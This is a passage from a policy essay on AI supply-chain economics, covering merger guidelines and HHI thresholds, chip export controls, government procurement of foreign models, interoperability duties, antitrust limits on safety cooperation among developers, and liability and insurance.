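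A company can invest without high profits as long as outside investors are willing to fund it. OpenAI's costs rose by about $4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its revenue rose by a little over $3 billion, and investors covered the difference. Profit would matter more if investors lost confidence, because a profitable chip designer could keep paying for research while a loss-making developer would have to cut back. For a government concerned with security, that resilience is a better reason to care about profit than the money itself.

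AI suppliers create fewer jobs than their revenue suggests. Nvidia earns $65 billion in a quarter but employs only tens of thousands of people. Data centres need many builders but few permanent staff. AI will affect employment more through how other businesses use it, and that effect could be positive or negative whichever country owns the suppliers.

### The gains to users

A country can benefit from AI without owning an AI company. Suppose a country's businesses spend $10 billion a year on AI, and the price of what they use falls by 80 percent. They save $8 billion a year. To get as much from profits at the rate in the example above, the country would need a company earning nearly $12 billion a year before tax.

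The OECD similarly concludes that countries with little AI industry can become more productive by adopting foreign models, but will receive only a small part of the profits from developing AI. It also warns that relying on imports can expose them to higher prices later. A price of $1 is a weaker reason to use a foreign model if the supplier can raise it to $5 once local alternatives have closed.

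A government's interest in high AI prices therefore depends on whether its citizens mainly sell AI or buy it. Americans do both. When a Chinese open model forces OpenAI to cut its prices, OpenAI's shareholders lose, while an American hospital that uses OpenAI's models saves money. If use stays the same, most of the effect is a transfer between Americans. If lower prices lead more people to use AI, Americans as a whole may gain, especially if serving the new users takes more American chips.

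By contrast, China's models are used heavily abroad but bring it little profit. Z.ai is one of the most-used developers on OpenRouter, yet Nvidia's net profit in one quarter was about 600 times Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025.

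## Which concerns justify public action, and by what means

A government can usually leave a sale alone if it affects only the buyer and the seller, and the buyer can go elsewhere. Some AI sales don't meet these conditions, but a large market share is not enough to show it. Four questions help to decide when public action is justified:

1. Does harm fall on people who took no part in the sale, such as the victims of a cyberattack that someone planned with a rented model?
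2. Can the holder of the share use it to withhold the product, watch its users, tamper with it or shut out rivals?
3. How long would customers need to replace the supplier?
4. Can an available instrument deal with the problem at an acceptable cost?

Competition law can justify action even without harm to outsiders, because it also protects buyers from a seller they can't avoid.

| Share | Harm to outsiders | Usable power | Time to replace | Instrument and cost | Case for action |
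|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and machines | High if supplies stop | Strong | Years | Stocks and new suppliers: cheap for metals, very expensive for lithography | Strong |
| Chip sales | Depends on the buyer | Strong over future deliveries | Years | Export licences: lost sales | Strong for refusing some buyers, weak for raising the share |
| Installed compute | High in hostile or careless hands | Strong | Years | Export licences and security conditions: moderate | Strong |
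| Model use | Moderate, from shared faults and misuse | Strong for closed models, mostly limited to tampering for open ones | Hours to months | Testing and purchasing limits: low if narrow | Limited to sensitive uses |
| Consumer products | Low | Strong over rivals' access to users | Minutes to months | Access and data-transfer duties: moderate | Moderate |
| Profit | Low | Weak | Not applicable | Subsidies: high, with a risk of retaliation | Weak |

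Chip companies have too little reason to protect themselves against a ban on gallium exports. If one company pays for a new refinery, its rivals can buy gallium there too, so each would rather wait for another to pay. Governments can solve this problem cheaply with public money because the industry uses little gallium. Establishing a second maker of ASML's machines would cost far more, so good relations with the Dutch government are a more realistic aim.

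A larger US share of chip sales does not by itself protect anyone. People are safer if the United States can refuse a licence to a dangerous buyer, and it could still do that with 70 percent of sales if allies made the other good chips. The case for action on installed compute is more direct, because a hostile state can use it to develop weapons or run cyberattacks and could not quickly rebuild a supply it had lost.

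Most customers can replace a model quickly, and Chinese models resemble American ones on most moral questions, so the remaining concerns about models are shared faults, misuse and hidden tampering. These matter more in a power station than in a shop. An assistant's owner can shut rivals out of a phone or messaging app, though this mainly harms the owner's users and those rivals. When profit shifts from one company to another, society as a whole loses little, and a government that subsidises its own company may only provoke another government to do the same.

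### Layers beyond chips, cloud and models

The table leaves out electricity, telecoms networks and robots. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report for the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) argue that American policy has a serious gap in these areas. The report compares China with a "G7+" bloc (the G7, the rest of the EU and six others, including South Korea and Taiwan) by scoring each layer on market size, share of supply and technical ability.

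| Layer | Rhodium's judgment |
|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant |
| Energy | China leads |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant |
| AI models | Level |
| Networks | G7+ slightly ahead |
| Connected devices | China dominant |
| Applications and services | G7+ dominant |

Goujon and colleagues think the usual focus on chips, cloud and models overstates the United States' strength, because it covers the layers where America is strongest today. They expect more of AI's value to come from machines such as robots and driverless cars. A delivery robot may run an American model on an American chip, but it also needs magnets, batteries and a mobile network. China could stop the robot's production by withholding the magnets.

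They think China's weakness is that it needs foreign markets for its factories' goods. They want allied countries to agree on network security standards that would keep out risky Chinese equipment, and to pool their demand so that other manufacturers can grow large enough to compete.

The argument is convincing for magnets and batteries, which would take years to replace. It is less certain that robots will matter as much as Goujon and colleagues expect. Beijing wants AI agents and devices to reach 70 percent penetration of China's economy by 2027, but Goujon and colleagues accept that this target is vague. Their scores treat the G7+ as one participant, although its members compete with each other and can refuse to cooperate. A definition of AI that includes batteries and undersea cables could justify almost any industrial subsidy, so each product needs to pass the four tests separately.

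### Merger review and the 1,800 threshold

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department can ask a court to block a merger that would reduce competition. Under their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the agencies presume harm if a merger would leave the HHI above 1,800 and raise it by more than 100. The previous version, from 2010, set those thresholds at 2,500 and 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

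If two firms with shares of a and b percent merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b², which equals 2ab. The agencies also presume harm if the merged company would have more than 30 percent of the market and the index would rise by more than 100. A company with 30 percent meets that condition by buying a rival with 2 percent (2 × 30 × 2 = 120). Winston & Strawn's *Key Antitrust Development FTC and DOJ Issue Final Merger Guidelines* notes that the agencies can challenge such a purchase even though the acquired company is small.

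If the largest developer on OpenRouter in July 2026, with 19 percent of tokens, had bought a rival with 15 percent, the index would have risen by 570, from about 1,150 to 1,720, still below 1,800. But the merged company's 34 percent share would have met the other condition. An agency would first have to decide whether OpenRouter's traffic is a market.

The 2023 Merger Guidelines remain in effect. The FTC announced in February 2025 that it would keep using them, and the Justice Department did the same, according to Reed Smith's *New FTC and DOJ Leadership Somewhat Surprisingly Sticks with 2023 Merger Guidelines*. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), which reviews the third quarter of 2026, still treats them as current. The guidelines do not bind the agencies, as Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025) notes, and judges decide the cases. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of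 the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) reports that courts have cited them mostly for principles also found in earlier versions, above all the presumption based on concentration.

The evidence on whether the lower thresholds work better is mixed. When *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) tested them on simulated mergers, they missed fewer harmful mergers than the 2010 thresholds but flagged many more harmless ones. A rule based only on how much the HHI rises might better detect mergers that let one company raise prices by itself.

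A threshold also catches only mergers between competitors. Nvidia and Hugging Face sell different things, so their merger does not raise the HHI of either layer. The agencies can still object that the owner of one layer could harm rivals in another. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) lists this among the concerns the guidelines emphasise.

A merger settlement can make the buyer's promises enforceable. According to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026), US federal agencies now often settle merger cases, and states are bringing more cases of their own. Twelve states sued to stop Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, then settled in September 2026 for promises that included releasing 30 films a year in cinemas, with fines for falling short. A similar settlement could make Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open legally binding.

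In an "acquihire", a large company hires a start-up's staff without buying the start-up, and it may not have to report the deal to the antitrust agencies. Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* reports that the agencies have asked for public comments that could lead to new reporting rules for such deals. A federal court in Texas had struck down their longer merger-notification form in February 2026, so they went back to the older form while the FTC appealed.

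A developer's losses alone would not excuse a harmful merger. To use the failing-firm defence under the merger guidelines, a company must be in grave danger of collapse, have little hope of recovering through bankruptcy and have looked for a less harmful buyer. OpenAI loses billions of dollars a quarter, but investors still fund it, so Microsoft could not easily use this defence to justify buying it.

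### Why merger law cannot reach a foreign monopoly

American merger law can stop two foreign companies from merging if the deal would harm American customers. If Samsung and Micron combined their memory businesses, the HHI would rise by 924 (2 × 22 × 21), and the agencies could object even if neither company were American.

But merger law applies only to mergers and acquisitions. China gained its share of the gallium market through years of investment in refineries, so an American court has no deal to block or undo. Having a monopoly is also not illegal in itself. Prosecutors would have to show that a company won or kept its monopoly through improper conduct, and a company that was first to make a difficult machine may have done nothing improper.

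Even a successful antitrust case would achieve little if a government controlled the supply. The Chinese government decides whether to license gallium exports, and American courts generally do not judge official acts that foreign states carry out in their own territory. The courts also can't order a refinery in China to sell to a customer in Texas. Only new suppliers, stockpiles or negotiation can reduce dependence on Chinese gallium.

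### Export controls

As of late 2026, American law requires licences to send advanced chips to China, and the November rule extends control to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. These are the strongest instruments for limiting China's installed compute, though Washington has often changed how strictly it applies them, as it did with the H20 and H200 chips.

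The export controls seem to have had an effect. Goujon and colleagues judge that they keep the computing power of China's AI data centres far below that of America's, and Chinese developers repeatedly name the shortage of compute as a main constraint. Smuggling, renting foreign machines and distillation make up for only part of the shortage. These developers have an interest in blaming foreign rules for their difficulties, but the high prices of H200 servers in China also point to a real shortage.

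The controls may also have helped Chinese models spread. Goujon and colleagues think the shortage pushed China towards cheap open-weight models that need little compute. The same policy could therefore have raised the American share of installed compute and lowered the American share of tokens, so a government judging its controls by "market share" could reach opposite conclusions depending on which share it measured.

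Gertz and Kilcrease argue for strict, firmly enforced limits on chips and chipmaking equipment. They add that a chip shortage in China leaves Chinese companies fewer chips for data centres abroad. But they warn that controls stop working if buyers can get equally good products elsewhere, and that better algorithms could let people train dangerous models with much less compute. They want the government to watch for both changes.

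### The American AI Exports Program

The Exports Program is in force, but nobody has yet published evidence that it caused a sale. The Commerce Department could test whether it does by comparing the 33 consortia it selected with the applicants it turned down. If, two years from now, the selected groups had signed contracts for 40 percent of their planned projects and the rejected groups for 35 percent, the program's effect would be at most about five percentage points. It would probably be smaller, because officials presumably chose the stronger applicants.

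Gertz and Kilcrease want Congress to give the programme enough money and staff, and they would also use it to spread security standards. A foreign buyer would have to protect its data centre against hackers and intruders, check who its customers are and audit how those customers use the machines. The same conditions would apply to export licences and to agreements with governments such as Saudi Arabia's, so that buyers could not choose the route with the weakest requirements.

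These conditions and the fear of losing access could deter some buyers. Goujon and colleagues criticise the assumption that governments will readily give up sovereignty for American technology, and report that the suspension of Fable 5 strengthened the objections. The US government could make American products more attractive by promising never to cut off paying customers, but it would then lose the leverage that is one reason for promoting them.

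### Foreign models in government purchasing

A government can refuse to use a model without banning it for everyone else. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. For wider restrictions, Gertz and Kilcrease point to existing federal powers: the Commerce Department can act against risky foreign technology in communications supply chains, a committee of federal agencies reviews foreign investments, and several departments can restrict named companies.

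Governments have to state which danger a purchasing rule is meant to prevent. A ban on DeepSeek's own app stops officials from sending questions to DeepSeek, but it does not protect against a hidden fault in a DeepSeek model that an American company runs. A ban on all Chinese models would also stop an agency from using one offline to translate public documents, where the risk is small.

Agencies may not know what they are buying, since an American tool such as Cursor can be built on Chinese weights. A useful rule would require sellers to disclose which model their product is built on, and agencies could then test that model based on how they plan to use it. No published study measures whether the existing bans have prevented a leak or an attack.

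Gertz and Kilcrease recommend that the government assess the leading Chinese models, publish security warnings and write testing guidelines for American companies that host them. They would restrict access only where the assessments justified it. They also want agencies to demand high safety standards from every supplier, since private buyers could copy those standards. The amount of AI the federal government buys limits its influence here.

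### Alternative supply and American open-weight models

A new refinery outside China is likely to cost more to run than an established Chinese one, so private lenders may not finance it. Suppose it must sell its metal for $600 a kilogram to survive, while Chinese metal sells for $250. A government that guaranteed the higher price for 50 tonnes a year would pay the difference, $17.5 million a year. If Chinese refiners cut their price to $100 to drive the refinery out of business, the annual cost would rise to $25 million. That is a small expense to protect an industry as large as chipmaking, though the same policy for dozens of materials could become expensive.

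Chip factories cost billions of dollars and take years to build. Gertz and Kilcrease want the United States to finish the plants it is subsidising under the CHIPS Act, and to use its 10 percent stake in Intel and investment promises from Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to get more built. Success would mean that American customers could still get advanced chips if Taiwan's factories stopped production. A rise in America's share of chip sales would not show whether they could.

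American open-weight models would give companies a domestic option that no one could withdraw. Gertz and Kilcrease suggest giving researchers public computing power to develop them and promoting them through the Exports Program. OpenAI released an open model in summer 2025, but Chinese models still gained share on OpenRouter the following year, so one release is probably not enough. Public funding also creates a safety risk, because the government could not recall a dangerous model it had helped publish.

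### When competition and compute subsidies help consumers

Qian, Mehra and Liu model these policies mathematically in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (December 2025 version). One developer supplies an AI model to two companies, which fine-tune it with their own data and sell competing products, such as assistants for lawyers. The developer first sets a price for fine-tuning and a price for inference. The companies then choose how much data to use, and finally set their own prices.

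Demand for the first company's product is 1 − p₁ − θₚ(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + θ_q(q₁ − q₂), where p is price and q is quality. θₚ measures how readily customers move to the cheaper product, and θ_q measures how readily they move to the better one. Using V units of data raises quality by V. It costs the developer c_F × V² in computing and the company c_V × V² in preparing the data.

A policy that makes prices easier to compare (a higher θₚ) lowers prices, but a company that earns less from each customer also gains less from improving its product, so it uses less data. Consumers benefit only if the price falls by more than the quality. Whether it does depends on c_F + 2c_V, the combined measure of computing and data-preparation costs.

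The table gives an example, calculated from the paper's equations, in which price competition (θₚ) doubles from 0.5 to 1. Consumer surplus is the value buyers receive above what they pay.

| | Cheap fine-tuning (c_F = 0.16) | Costly fine-tuning (c_F = 2.16) |
|---|---|---|
| Product price | 0.990 → 0.911 | 0.750 → 0.715 |
| Quality added by fine-tuning | 0.709 → 0.579 | 0.122 → 0.116 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.518 → 0.446 | 0.139 → 0.160 |
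| Consumers' gain if the state pays half the computing cost | 0.153 | 0.047 |
| Cost of that subsidy | 0.123 | 0.106 |

*Other values: c_V = 0.42, θ_q = 0.5 and no initial quality. The subsidy rows use θₚ = 0.5.*

When fine-tuning is cheap, companies do a lot of it, and more price competition makes them cut back so much that consumers are worse off despite lower prices. When it is expensive, companies do little of it anyway, so more competition gives consumers lower prices with almost no loss of quality.

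By contrast, subsidies are worth the public money only when computing and data preparation are cheap, even though they always raise consumer surplus. When costs are high, each dollar of subsidy buys less extra quality. Even when costs are low, an overly generous subsidy leads companies to fine-tune more than it is worth. Qian and colleagues cite programmes in Beijing and Shenzhen that cover up to 30 and 50 percent of computing costs.

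In the model, cheaper computing strengthens the case for subsidies and weakens the case for price competition. Policies that help customers compare quality benefit consumers at any cost level but reduce the two companies' profits. The paper's policy discussion contradicts its main results in places. It recommends subsidies for health care because medical data are expensive to prepare, but its propositions imply that subsidies are least likely to pay off there.

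The model assumes a single developer, so customers can't respond to a high price by downloading Qwen and fine-tuning it themselves. It also assumes two similar companies, demand that changes linearly with price and quality, and no computing cost for inference, a large expense for real developers. Its test of a subsidy's value counts consumers' gains but not companies' profits. The model is a good reason not to assume that lower prices always help, but a government can't use it to judge whether today's costs are high or low.

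### Interoperability duties

Interoperability means products from different companies can work together. An interoperability rule for AI assistants could require a phone maker to let rival assistants open apps, or require the company that owns an assistant to export a user's stored memory in a form that rivals can read.

The EU already has rules of the first kind. Its Digital Markets Act requires Apple and Google to give other companies' services free access to the same phone features their own services use. The order on WhatsApp and the American remedies against Google impose narrower duties on particular companies. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that enforcers in the United States, Europe and Britain are also pursuing AI bundling, in which a company ties its AI product to another product people already use.

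The WhatsApp order brought ChatGPT back within weeks. No one has published how many people then used a rival there, so it is unknown whether the order made the market more competitive. Sharing Google's search data might achieve little, if the simulation by Allcott and colleagues is right. Letting people move an assistant's memory to another assistant could do more, because it would make switching easier.

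That memory may contain medical details, passwords and other people's messages. A carelessly written export rule would help a fraudster who tricked someone into transferring the memory to a fake assistant. A safer rule would require the user to confirm the transfer and the receiving company to meet a security standard. But if the standard were too high, only the largest companies could receive the data.

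### What developers may agree on for safety

American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers can generally share information about a new jailbreak or design a common safety test, as long as they don't also discuss prices, customers or launch dates. An agreement to stop training for six weeks is much riskier legally, because it delays a product customers want.

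Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an association of engineers that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. It held that a court can't excuse an agreement on the ground that competition itself is harmful. Developers face less legal risk if they jointly ask Congress for a law. A legally required waiting period, such as the one Amodei proposed, would apply to everyone without any private agreement.

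Guidance on cooperation between competitors is incomplete. U.S. antitrust agencies last issued guidelines in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* reported in July 2026 that they were working on new ones. In April 2026 the White House said it would help developers cooperate against distillation, but it had published no details by May, according to Gertz and Kilcrease. European officials have said they can act against companies that share pricing information even without a formal agreement, according to Mayer Brown.

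Gertz and Kilcrease worry that strict competition policy would punish useful cooperation. They also expect officials to have more influence through voluntary commitments when there are only a few developers.

A government can make developers more careful without accepting mergers. In the simplest race model, teams are safer when the number of teams multiplied by their enmity is lower. With five rivals and an enmity of 1, that figure is 5. A merger between two of them lowers it to 4, while an agreement that halves their enmity lowers it to 2.5 and leaves customers with five suppliers.

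Gertz and Kilcrease therefore propose a safe harbour, a written promise that the agencies will not prosecute certain kinds of safety cooperation. They would combine it with guidance that calls competition in AI a national priority and defines acceptable levels of concentration. Those levels would be hard to define, because a developer can have a small share of tokens and a large share of revenue.

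A safe harbour could also protect a cartel. Large developers might agree on a test too expensive for smaller ones, or claim that a delay was for safety when its purpose was to keep prices high. Gertz and Kilcrease accept that companies too often cite national security to get softer rules. The agencies could reduce this risk by requiring developers to publish any agreement, let smaller rivals join and renew it after a fixed period. A pause would still need stricter approval than a shared list of jailbreaks, because customers would lose more if the reason for it were false.

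### Disclosure, liability and insurance

A developer with almost no market share can still release a dangerous model. Gertz and Kilcrease recommend several rules that would apply regardless of market share. Developers would have to tell CAISI, confidentially at first, about serious incidents and about models that exceed set thresholds for helping to make weapons. The duty would also cover internal models.

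Gertz and Kilcrease also want Congress to decide who pays when AI causes harm. If a hospital's scheduling tool fails, the fault could lie with the model's developer, the company that built the tool, or the hospital, if it ignored a warning. Clear rules would give each a reason to take the precautions within its control. Gertz and Kilcrease oppose a broad exemption like the one that protects social media companies from liability for what their users post.

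Insurers could then charge careful companies less, but they have little data on how often AI systems fail or how much damage they do. Gertz and Kilcrease suggest having independent certifiers check products for insurers. Insurance works best for frequent, limited losses, such as a billing agent that overcharges customers. It would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the developer and its insurer own.
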